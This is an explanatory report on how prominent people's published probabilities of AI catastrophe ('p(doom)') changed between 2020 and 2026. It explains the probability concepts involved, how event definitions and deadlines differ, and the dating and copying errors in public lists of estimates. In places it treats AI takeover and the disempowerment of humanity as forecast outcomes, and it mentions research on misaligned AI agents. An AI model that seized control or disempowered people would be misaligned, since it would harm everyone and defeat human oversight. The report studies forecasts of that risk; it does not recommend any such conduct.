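# How prominent people's published probabilities of AI catastrophe changed, 2020–2026

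## What it means to publish a probability of AI catastrophe

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. "Doom" means whatever disaster the speaker has in mind, often without defining it. Safety researchers, heads of AI companies and critics of the idea have publicly given figures from practically zero to above 99% since about 2020.

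A fair number of these people have given more than one probability, sometimes years apart, and their answers often differ. Some of these differences are changes of mind, but others come from a different question, a different idea of doom, or a journalist repeating an old number. Telling them apart starts with understanding what kind of number a p(doom) is.

### Credences, frequencies and averages

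Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a claim a credence, and they usually give the number meaning through betting. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, your credence in an event is 10% if 0.10 is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. This assumes that you have exactly one such price, which you may not. Someone with a vague opinion might buy only below 0.05 and sell only above 0.50, and would report that opinion more honestly as a range. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in late 2023, gave such a range when he told HuffPost that his figure moved between 5% and 50%, according to *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026).

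Nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end, so such bets are a poor way to measure how likely a person thinks it is. One solution in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to define a person's credence as the price they regard as fair for a bet, whether or not they would ever place it. This definition can be applied to p(doom), but the figures are still people's reports of their own opinions, with no money at stake.

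Under the frequency interpretation, a probability is the share of cases, within some reference class, in which the event occurs. *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* gives the example of rolling a die. If the probability of a two is one in six, then over many rolls the share of twos tends towards one in six. Insurers and aircraft engineers work with numbers of this sort. AI catastrophe has no reference class, because nobody has data on how many civilisations survived after building superhuman machines.

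Much of the public alarm about these figures comes from this difference. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that a 10% p(doom) inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it much as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison is misleading about evidence, because an aircraft engineer's number would be based on flight hours and component tests. It is fairer about the stakes, because somebody who sincerely holds a credence of 10% should act on it much as they would act on a measured rate of 10%. The mathematician Gowers (2026) makes this kind of calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, noting that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight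 million lives in expectation.

Unlike a frequency, which changes when somebody counts more cases, a credence can change because a person read a good argument or noticed a flaw in an old one, even if nothing new has happened in the world.

A survey average need not match any respondent's opinion, and it can change when different people respond, even if nobody changes their mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how probable it was that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years. The 655 answers had a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5%. If five people answer 1%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5%, but the one high answer raises the mean to 14.2%. If someone who answers 5% replaces the person who answered 50%, the mean falls to 5.2%.

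Real surveys have this weakness too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, on a similar question, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer between 40% and 60% before the talk. These people had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so the gap between their answers and the researchers' is not evidence of a trend. Opinion polls are even less informative about probabilities. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. These percentages measure how many people are concerned, and a concerned person might put the probability at 2% or 90%.

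### Extinction, takeover and existential catastrophe

People who give a p(doom) usually have one of three events in mind. Extinction is the death of all humans. AI takeover means AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes, whether or not most people die. Existential catastrophe, the widest term, covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

An existential catastrophe can be an extinction, a takeover or neither. In a household, for example, a gas leak that kills the whole family is extinction without a takeover. If the lodger changes the locks, empties the bank accounts and permanently decides what the family eats and where it sleeps, that is a takeover without extinction. If the family, through its own quarrels, signs away the house and everything it will ever earn, that is neither. All three would be existential catastrophes if they happened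 to humanity as a whole.

The wide term, "existential catastrophe", exists because people who study these risks worry about more than death. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists outcomes that would be comparably bad even if humans survived: an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, or a war or pandemic after which the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation. She also shows that the term's boundaries are unclear. If intelligent and sentient machines replaced humanity, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, so two people who expect the same takeover could disagree about whether it counts. Permanence is also hard to establish, because an observer in the first years of a global dictatorship could not know whether it would last, and so could not be certain whether an existential catastrophe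 had happened.

Every extinction of the relevant kind is an existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently give extinction the higher probability. Suppose someone gives extinction 20% and existential catastrophe 10%. An opponent could sell them a ticket on extinction for 0.20 and buy one from them on existential catastrophe for 0.10, where each ticket pays 1 if its event happens. They start 0.10 down. If humanity dies out, the two payouts cancel. If some other existential catastrophe happens, they owe 1 and receive nothing. If neither happens, no ticket pays. They lose money in all three cases. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the threat of one is a standard argument that credences should obey the rules of probability. These rules require only consistency, so one person at 1% and another at 90% can both satisfy them.

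In practice, people use the same word for all of these events. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction. A week earlier, Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Gowers specifies that he means only extinction by AI. A researcher who thinks takeover is fairly likely and extinction much less likely could honestly answer 20% to one interviewer and 5% to another without changing their views.

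### How the term spread

The term "p(doom)" was probably first used in May 2009, to make fun of doom-sayers. In the comments on LessWrong, a forum where much early thinking about AI risk took place, the programmer Tim Tyler asked why p(doom) had been overestimated so consistently. He was writing about the end of the world in general, not AI in particular, and suspected that many people who announced it wanted attention. "Doom sells," he wrote. His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. Worried researchers later adopted the term for their own estimates.

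For some years it remained community shorthand, while explicit numbers for AI appeared occasionally. In 2017, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers addressing global problems, estimated the risk of a severe, even existential catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Around 2020 and 2021, such numbers began to appear in books and long reports. In *The Precipice* (discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk to humanity's future this century at 1 in 6 and gave a separate figure for AI within that total.

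Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* followed in 2021. In the discussion under it, one commenter worried that readers anchor on the lowest figure in a published range. The commenter also quoted a 2017 note, based on private correspondence with researchers, which said that at least 80% of specialists in the field 80,000 Hours was summarising put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. If that is right, the published estimate was lower than what most of the field believed. This is weak evidence because it is one person's account of private correspondence, but it is a reminder that people who publish a probability know others will read it.

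The press began to use the term p(doom) widely in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and over the following months Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped lay the foundations of modern neural networks, began to warn publicly about where the technology was heading. By summer, news outlets were explaining p(doom) to general readers as a strange custom of the AI world.

Mass attention came three years later, in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post on X accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Axios counted more than 110 million views within the week. The story drew more attention when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Gowers had been drafting an essay on extinction risk, but the subject became widely discussed while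 he was busy with other things, and he started again. By October, the economist Harford (2026) was calling P(doom) "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

### Where people state their figures

A probability can reach the public through a book, a technical report, a forum comment, a podcast, a post on X or a reply to a reporter. Wright's short article draws on a forum comment, a New York Times story, the HuffPost interview and several posts on X. The setting largely determines how fully the number is defined. A report has room to specify the event and the deadline in detail, but a podcast guest has to do so in a sentence or two.

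Most published figures began as spoken answers to someone else's question, partly because many of the people who gave them don't think the number deserves a written defence. Scribner reports that Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", though he has given a figure when interviewers wanted one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that he never knew how to put an exact number on the probability.

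The question "What's your p(doom)?" also does some harm because it sounds complete, so neither side feels a need to say which event they mean or by when. Harford calls the result a "ritual exchange" of estimates. He contrasts it with the forecasting research of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who insists on an outcome that people can check and a date by which to check it. Harford notes that even with both, waiting to see whether everyone dies is not a wholly satisfactory test.

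Loose questions matter because wording can have a huge effect on answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI, and answers to differently worded questions differed by a factor approaching a million. The estimates were much lower when participants had first seen example odds for other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and their answers may well vary less, but there is little reason to think they are immune to these effects when a host asks them without warning.

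Retellings can also change a forecast's deadline. Shendruk correctly quotes Hubinger's statement about "the next decade", but a few lines later gives its deadline as 2030, which is four years away. A reader who saw only the second version would think Hubinger's forecast was considerably more alarming than it was.

### What counts as a change

Showing that someone has changed their mind requires two dated statements from that person. The difference between them is a revision if both concern the same event, period and assumptions. A more worried person appearing in the headlines doesn't show that anyone has revised their estimate, and neither does a rise in a survey's mean.

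Each estimate has to be dated to when the person gave it, which is easily confused with the date of an article that repeats it. Wright's piece, published in September 2026 in the week after Hubinger's post, cites that post alongside Shear's range from 2023 and a 70% estimate that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave in 2024. Someone skimming the piece could easily think all three opinions were current that month.

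People also say that they have grown more or less worried without giving numbers, which is decent evidence of the direction of the change but not of its size. Small numerical changes deserve some caution too. If Shear had said 20% one year and 25% the next, both answers would have been well inside the range he gave HuffPost, and the difference might reflect only the day he was asked.

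## What must match before two figures can be compared

A p(doom) figure has five parts: the event, the time horizon, the assumptions behind it, whose judgement it reflects, and its form (a single number, a range or a bound). If two figures differ in any of these, the gap between them may not reflect any change of mind.

Imagine a researcher whose opinions never change. She thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds advanced AI by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100. If it arrives by either date, she puts the probability that it has caused an existential catastrophe by then at 20%, and she expects one in four of those catastrophes to be an extinction. Depending on the question, she could honestly give any of these answers:

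| Part that changes | What she is reporting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Existential catastrophe by 2050, in her own view | 10% |
| Event | Extinction by 2050 | 2.5% |
| Time horizon | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 18% |
| Assumptions | Existential catastrophe by 2050, if advanced AI exists by then | 20% |
| Judgement | Existential catastrophe by 2050, after giving equal weight to colleagues who say 2% | 6% |
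| Form | Existential catastrophe by 2050, as a bound | "over 5%" |

A journalist who got the 2.5% from her one year and the 20% the next could report that her fears had grown eightfold.

### The event

In June 2025 the forecaster Peter Wildeford put doom at 20–30% and literal extinction below 5%, in a comment on the blogger Liam Robins's essay *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025). Much of the difference came from futures in which people survive, and may even live well, but no longer control what happens to them. Another commenter was surprised, because he had always taken p(doom) to mean extinction and assumed that losing control would lead to it anyway.

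The gap between a person's probabilities of AI takeover and human extinction should depend on what they think AI systems would do after taking over. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about 25% of the time. Somebody who agrees and puts takeover at 40% should put extinction by this route at 10%. Greenblatt also argues that changing this estimate from 10% to 90% probably shouldn't alter anyone's actions much. That may be why people in the field often don't distinguish carefully between takeover and extinction, which makes their figures harder to compare. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, avoids the problem by giving separate probabilities for takeover, mass death and an irreversibly damaged future.

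David Denkenberger asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people work on such risks, to choose the mildest outcome they would still call doom. The options ranged from extinction and worse to a much richer but much more unequal world. Between these were an AI that keeps about a thousand people alive in a space station and a bloodless takeover after which human welfare rises quickly. Of the 21 people who answered, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom.

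Denkenberger also asked for probabilities on the assumption that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at all significant cognitive tasks. Twelve people gave a median of 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life. The medians for disempowerment without mass loss of life and for doom overall were also 15%, though only five to seven people answered each of these later questions. Someone who answered 15% for both mass loss of life and disempowerment without it would have a p(doom) of 15% or 30%, depending on whether disempowerment counts as doom. The choice matters far more for Denkenberger, who answered 15% for mass death and 60% for disempowerment without it.

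Details in how a question defines catastrophe can also make figures hard to compare. Robins had cited a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which forecasters sceptical of AI risk gave an average probability of 0.12%. Wildeford, who had taken part, replied that the question was about literal extinction. The other commenter checked and found that it also covered "unrecoverable collapse", meaning a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. A third commenter pointed out that an AI could seize total power, keep more than a million people alive and still fall outside this definition. So even a participant misremembered what the question covered, and the 0.12% leaves out most of what Wildeford calls doom.

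### The arrival of advanced AI

A person's probability of catastrophe by some date T depends partly on when they expect advanced AI. Leaving aside catastrophes that weaker systems might cause:

P(catastrophe by T) = P(advanced AI by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given advanced AI by T)

Suppose the second factor is 20%. If the person thinks advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving by T, the product is 10%. If rapid progress leads them to raise that chance to 90%, the product becomes 18%. They have nearly doubled their p(doom) without changing their view of alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

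Expecting advanced AI sooner raises a person's probability of catastrophe most for near deadlines. Someone who gives advanced AI a 95% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it does, has a figure of 19% for that date. Becoming certain that it will arrive by 2100 would raise this only to 20%. In practice, the chance of catastrophe if AI arrives may rise as well, since a person who expects AI sooner may also think researchers will have less time to make it safe.

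Some people report only the second factor. Scribner notes that many AI leaders and researchers think doom becomes more likely once AGI arrives, and a listener can easily miss whether their figures assume that it has. Comparing a figure that assumes AGI with one that doesn't can make a rise look like a fall. If the person above had said "20% if we build it" before the rapid progress and "18% by 2050" afterwards, they would seem to have become slightly less worried, even though their probability of doom by 2050 had risen from 10% to 18%.

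Conditional figures can assume other things too, most often that governments do or don't intervene. Suppose someone puts the risk at 40% if companies race ahead and 10% if governments agree to slow them down. If they see a 25% chance of an agreement, their overall figure is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 32.5%. If they raise that chance to 50%, their overall figure falls to 25%, although their conditional figures haven't changed.

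### From one deadline to another

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 10% of humanity. Their median answers were 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100 (quoted in Robins 2026, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*). The 2100 figure is 24 times the 2030 figure, although the questions differed only in their deadline.

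The simplest way to convert between deadlines is to assume a constant yearly risk, h. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)^n, so the probability of a catastrophe within n years is

1 − (1 − h)^n

A 10% risk over ten years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1.05%. Over a century, this comes to 65%.

The superforecasters' medians are close to what a constant risk of 0.035% a year from 2026 would give, which is about 0.8% by 2050 and 2.6% by 2100. But many people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated in a short period, so a formula that assumes constant risk can be badly wrong for their estimates.

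The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction between state risks and step risks. As *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk comes from being in a particular condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. Asteroid impact is an example, since an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and the total risk need not depend on how long the move takes. AI is perhaps the clearest example, since much of the danger may lie in first creating systems more capable than people.

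Someone might be sure that the transition to advanced AI will happen within ten years and give it a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If they think a world that gets through it will be safe, their figure for the century is also 10%, but the constant-risk formula gives 65%. The formula can also underestimate risk. Someone who gives 20% for the century and expects 90% of that risk to fall in the next ten years has a ten-year figure of 18%, but the formula gives 2.2%.

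Nobody can reliably convert a person's probability of catastrophe within a century into one for a decade without knowing when that person expects the danger to come. The only safe inference is that the probability for a longer period is at least as high as for any shorter period within it, as long as the event and assumptions are the same.

The same words can refer to different periods. Someone who says "within ten years" in 2023 and again in 2026 means by 2033 the first time and by 2036 the second. If the end date is fixed, the probability should fall slightly each year that passes without a catastrophe, provided the person learns nothing else. At a constant risk of 1% a year, it would fall from 14.0% with fifteen years left to 13.1% with fourteen.

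### Other people's opinions

An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own reasoning, including arguments they learned from others. For an all-things-considered figure, the person also gives weight to other people's opinions. Geoffrey Hinton has given both at the same time, and his independent impression was much higher than the figure he reached after considering his colleagues' views.

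Independent impressions and all-things-considered figures can change separately. The researcher in the table went from 10% to 6% by giving equal weight to colleagues who said 2%. If those colleagues later said 12%, her all-things-considered figure would rise to 11%, even if she had heard no new arguments. If they then treated her 11% as fresh evidence and raised their own figures again, the whole group could grow more worried just by reacting to one another's figures. This is a good reason to track independent impressions, even though all-things-considered figures are usually the better guide to action.

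### Measuring the size of a revision

Even when two figures are comparable, subtracting one from the other is a poor measure of the revision near 0% and 100%. Going from 1% to 3% is a change of only two percentage points, but it triples the probability and takes fairly strong evidence to justify.

Odds handle this better. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. By Bayes' rule, a person who sees new evidence should multiply their odds by a likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence would be if the catastrophe were coming, divided by how probable it would be if it weren't. Taking the natural logarithm turns this multiplication into addition:

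log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The size of a revision is the second log-odds minus the first. On this scale, evidence with a given likelihood ratio changes every estimate by the same amount, whatever the starting probability.

| Revision | Percentage points | Odds before and after | Odds multiply by | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.111 to 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 20% to 80% | 60 | 0.25 to 4 | 16 | 2.77 |
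| 1% to 3% | 2 | 0.0101 to 0.0309 | 3.06 | 1.12 |

Measured by the change in odds, a move from 1% to 3% is a bigger revision than a move from 10% to 20%. Evidence that moves someone from 10% to 20% has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, so it would move someone at 50% to 69% and someone at 1% to only 2.2%.

The size of a change in probability is easy to misjudge without calculating it. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a 2025 debate on Liron Shapira's podcast, Robins raised his figure from 3% to 8%. Shapira rightly said that odds show how big this change was, but he compared it to going from 50% to more than 90%. The same change in log-odds, 1.03, would take someone from 50% to about 74%.

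Log-odds measure how far an opinion has moved, but they are a poor guide to how much the move matters. Percentage points are the right unit for deciding whether to allow a technology, because a rise from 20% to 80% adds 60 percentage points of risk, while a rise from 1% to 3% adds two.

Mismatched comparisons can also produce misleadingly large gaps on this scale. The imaginary researcher's answers of 2.5% and 20% are 2.28 apart, although she never changed her mind. The superforecasters' figures for 2030 and 2100 are 3.20 apart, which is more than the gap between 20% and 80%.

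Change usually can't be measured from bounds. Someone who says "over 80%" one year and "over 90%" the next may have believed 95% both times. "Under 1%" is even less informative, since it covers both 0.9% and one in a million, which are about 9 apart in log-odds. Wide ranges have the same problem. Emmett Shear's 5% to 50% spans 2.94 in log-odds, so he could revise his estimate by more than the difference between 20% and 80% and still be within that range.

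Taking the midpoint of a range, or treating "over 80%" as 80%, produces a number that the person never gave. Two ranges or bounds show a change only when they don't overlap. Someone who goes from "under 10%" to "over 50%" has moved up by at least 2.20 in natural log-odds, but the exact size of the increase is unknown.

### An itemised estimate

Robins, a blogger who was a mathematics student at George Washington University in 2025, isn't one of the prominent figures this report tracks. His estimates are useful because he published the separate probabilities behind them twice, about a year apart, so readers can see which parts changed.

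Robins used a framework that Shapira calls the Doom Train, which lists eleven possible reasons not to expect doom. He combined two of them, gave no usable number for the last, which concerns whether predicting doom is sound reasoning, and connected the rest in a flow chart. His first version came to 30.63% before adjustment and 2.76% after. Within a couple of weeks, he had read Anthropic research on misaligned AI agents and cut his probability that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. That lowered his probability that AI won't try to conquer the universe from 50% to 25% and produced the 2025 figures below.

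| Claim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People will stop a misaligned AGI in time | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% | 25% |
| Aligning superintelligence is a tractable problem | 20% | 20% |
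| Once it is aligned, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| A misaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |
| **P(doom) on his own model** | **37.5%** | **42.22%** |
| **P(doom) after adjustment** | **3.38%** | **17.42%** |

Three claims changed between the two columns, and their effects partly cancelled out. Changing only the date of AGI would have given about 42.0% in his model, as would changing only the claim about moral goodness. His greater confidence that people will stop a misaligned AGI would have lowered the total to about 34.1%. He became more hopeful about this because a series of serious but survivable AI incidents had got the attention of companies and governments, which made him expect risks to emerge gradually. Altogether, his model's estimate moved by only 0.20 in log-odds.

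His adjusted figure moved by 1.80, about nine times as far. In 2025 he had multiplied his model's answer by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and top officials seemed to be unworried too. Together these cut it by 91%. In 2026 he dropped the first and third factors. Nobody could have been around to observe an earlier human extinction, he argued, and he now thought it had been naive to read officials' silence as a sign of safety. He kept the superforecasters but trusted them less, partly because they had given only a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. He gave their 0.88% a weight of 60% and his own model 40%:

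0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

If he had applied the old adjustment to the new model, he would have got 3.8%. Almost all of the rise from 3.38% therefore came from a change in how he treats other people's opinions. Robins says much the same, but anyone who read only the titles of his posts would probably think that a year of AI news had made him five times as worried.

Robins's adjustments also depend heavily on arithmetic that he could reasonably have done differently. Bayes factors should multiply odds, as Shapira explained in the debate, but Robins had multiplied probabilities. Applied to the odds, the same three factors turn 37.5% into 5.1%, not 3.38%. In 2026 he averaged percentages, and acknowledged that he could have used a logarithmic scale. With the same 60% weight, averaging log-odds gives 4.9%. Averaging percentages makes the superforecasters' exact answer nearly irrelevant,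 because his figure would have been 16.9% even if they had said zero. Their 0.88% is also the probability that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050, while his model is about doom and uses 2040 as its date for AGI.

The items are also open to doubt. Shapira warned that his own eleven claims aren't independent, so multiplying them gives a rough approximation at best, and that a little brainstorming would produce extra factors that raise the answer again. A commenter on the first essay suspected that Robins might have chosen different adjustments if his model had given a different answer. Before he started, Robins believed the figure was between 1% and 5%. He conceded that landing in the middle of that range looked like confirmation bias, but denied aiming for it. During the debate he put 95% error bars on his 3% that ran from about 0.1% to 80% or 90%, a range that includes every estimate he has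 published since.

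## The public lists of estimates and where their entries come from

Robins explained publicly how he reached his figure, but most prominent people never have. Readers usually see their estimates in lists that show a name beside a percentage. These lists save a lot of searching, and journalists often copy from them, but they contain many small errors, some of which can be mistaken for changes of mind.

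### Who compiles the lists

The earliest of the main collections is a spreadsheet that Michael Aird made in connection with his work at the research group Convergence Analysis. Aird (2020) announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum that April in *Database of existential risk estimates*. It covers existential risks of every kind, including AI. Aird wanted it to be a "living document" and asked readers to comment wherever he had misread an estimate or missed some context. An example of such context is that Ord's figures in *The Precipice* already allow for the efforts he expects people to make against each risk. He has said they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. Aird also offered a blank spreadsheet for people to write down their own probabilities before looking at anyone else's.

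PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop companies from building ever more powerful AI, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* that mixes named people with survey averages and physical dangers such as a gunshot wound to the chest. It places ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette (an 84% chance of death if the cylinder is spun before each pull) between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The page begins with a warning that people define doom differently and often give no time horizon, and it ends by asking readers to join PauseAI.

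PauseAI has also reversed the order of its list. Its November 2024 draft ran from the lowest figure to the highest and began with Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta and a well-known critic of fears about AI catastrophe. By May 2026, the list ran from highest to lowest and began with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks doom is nearly certain.

The table in Wikipedia's *P(doom)* article, which volunteers edit, listed 39 people in December 2026. It is the easiest of these lists to check because editors cite a source for each figure and sometimes quote the person in a footnote.

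The academics William Leiss and Richard Smith made a chart, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, to accompany a forthcoming book. It sorts people by their reasoning, from those who think external control of AI will be enough to those who think alignment is unsolvable. This is better than sorting by the size of the estimate, since two people at 20% may have opposite reasons. But it requires Leiss and Smith to judge what each person thinks, using categories from their own theory. They have a strong view themselves, and in *Treacherous Tech* they call for an indefinite worldwide pause on frontier AI.

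Their chart flags a conflict of interest for anyone who leads or co-founded a company building frontier systems. That seems fair, but the chart doesn't flag campaigners or people who have written books about the danger, who also have something at stake.

### From Bengio's remark to a table cell

In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio told Australia's ABC News, "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." He based this partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI systems or people would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so something else presumably lowered his estimate. The original article therefore left out some of his reasoning, as well as a definition of "catastrophic".

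PauseAI's list gives only Bengio's name, a short description and a percentage. It leaves out the hesitation in "around, like", the decade he mentioned, and the fact that he counts deliberate misuse of AI by people as part of the catastrophe. A reader who takes doom to mean a takeover by machines wouldn't guess that misuse is included.

Wikipedia's editors kept more detail. In May 2025, their table listed 20% for Bengio, with a footnote giving the two inputs to that estimate. But the footnote left out the sentence in which he said 20%, so the only numbers in it were 50% and "greater than 50". By June, the table listed 50%, citing the same article. An editor may have changed the cell to match the footnote, mistaking Bengio's probability of human-level AI for his probability of catastrophe.

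The mistake was still there in March 2026. By December, editors had restored Bengio's 20% and quoted him in the footnote. Anyone saving copies of the table over time would have seen his figure rise by 1.39 in log-odds and later fall by the same amount, although both figures were based on the same interview.

### Checking entries against their sources

Wikipedia's December 2026 table lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, at 5–50% and dates the figure 23 May 2025, but he gave it in 2011. An interviewer had asked him by email for the probability of human extinction as a result of badly done AI. Legg replied that it depended on the period, and that for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He doubted that anybody had a good estimate. The entry therefore looks like a recent forecast, although Legg had said he didn't know and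 his figures covered only the year after human-level AI.

The wrong date given for the Legg interview, 23 May 2025, is the day a Wikipedia editor last consulted the source, as recorded in the article's reference. At least two other entries contain the same error, and two more contain a different one.

| Entry | Date in the table | Date of the source | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 23 May 2025 | 2011 | Date of consultation |
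| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | 19 June 2024 | 11 March 2024 | Date of consultation |
| Benjamin Mann, Anthropic co-founder | 22 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | Date of consultation |
| Grady Booch, software engineer | 7 December 2023 | 12 July 2023 | Day and month swapped |
| Dan Hendrycks | 7 December 2023 | 12 July 2023 | Day and month swapped |

The two-day discrepancy in the date of Mann's entry makes no difference, but the five-month one for Hendrycks matters more. His footnote records that he raised his estimate from about 20% two years earlier to over 80%, so the wrong date misdates both estimates.

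Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, has an entry of 10–90%. It comes from an August 2022 post in which he wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was saying which estimates he considered overconfident. His own estimate could have moved from 15% to 85% without making the entry wrong.

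Karnofsky's remark also assumed a "nearcast", which he explains in Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* as a scenario where transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Wikipedia's footnote quotes him on this, but anyone who copies only the table cell loses the assumption.

Wikipedia lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10–25%, with a date of 17 September 2025. The source for that date, Axios' *Amodei on AI*, reports that he gave a single figure of 25% for things going "really, really badly". The range dates from 2023. In 2025 Wikipedia's editors were still citing a New York Times article and a post on X for it, both from that year, and they later replaced these citations with the Axios story but kept the range. A year after that story, Scribner's explainer for Axios still gave 10–25%.

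The table's date for LeCun's entry, under 0.01%, comes from a retelling. It gives 7 April 2024, when TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* repeated the figure. Thomas had already printed it in the Spectator that March, in *Are we ready for P(doom)?*, and he had taken it from PauseAI. Both lists also quote LeCun's comparison with an asteroid. The comparison may have come first, and someone else may have converted it into the percentage, which is the most precise-looking sceptical figure in the table.

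### How lists feed one another

Thomas credited PauseAI for his numbers. He introduced them as the views of "true experts in the AI field", although some came from a blogger, the founder of a cryptocurrency network and Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He also described the FTC, which enforces antitrust and consumer-protection law, as the body monitoring AI safety.

From June 2025 until at least March 2026, Wikipedia's editors listed Karnofsky at 50% and cited Thomas's magazine article. Thomas had copied the figure from PauseAI, and it doesn't match Karnofsky's post. Since 50% is the midpoint of 10–90%, somebody may have converted the range to a single number.

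Other compilers also draw on existing lists. Windows Central published values from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, and Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* refers readers to PauseAI and Wikipedia for compiled figures. Someone who finds the same percentage in four places may think that four people have checked it. The wider study of existential risk has a similar weakness. According to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, researchers still often cite claims based on poorly used forecasting methods, even where more reliable estimates exist.

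Translation can also introduce errors. PauseAI lists its founder, Joep Meindertsma, with a note that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'", meaning that most of his probability of avoiding doom came from a pause. Pause IA's French list, *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, mistranslates this as the remaining 60% *believing* that we can pause, which turns his probability into a share of people.

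### What changed between stored versions

Two stored drafts of PauseAI's page, from around the time of Thomas's article, have the note "Specifically means AI takeover" beside the name of Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. PauseAI's later draft omits the note, which was still missing in May 2026. Thomas had also left it out. Without it, a reader is likely to assume that Buterin meant extinction, or whatever the person in the next row meant.

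Paul Christiano's entry also lost a note. In PauseAI's early draft, the note explained that his estimate of cumulative risk rises to 50% once human-level AI exists, and Thomas printed the entry as 10–20%, "but up to 50 per cent" with such AI. By November 2024 the note was gone and Christiano was listed higher, beside people at 50%. The conditional figure had apparently become the main one. A reader comparing the two versions might think his estimate had risen sharply, but the early draft already included both figures.

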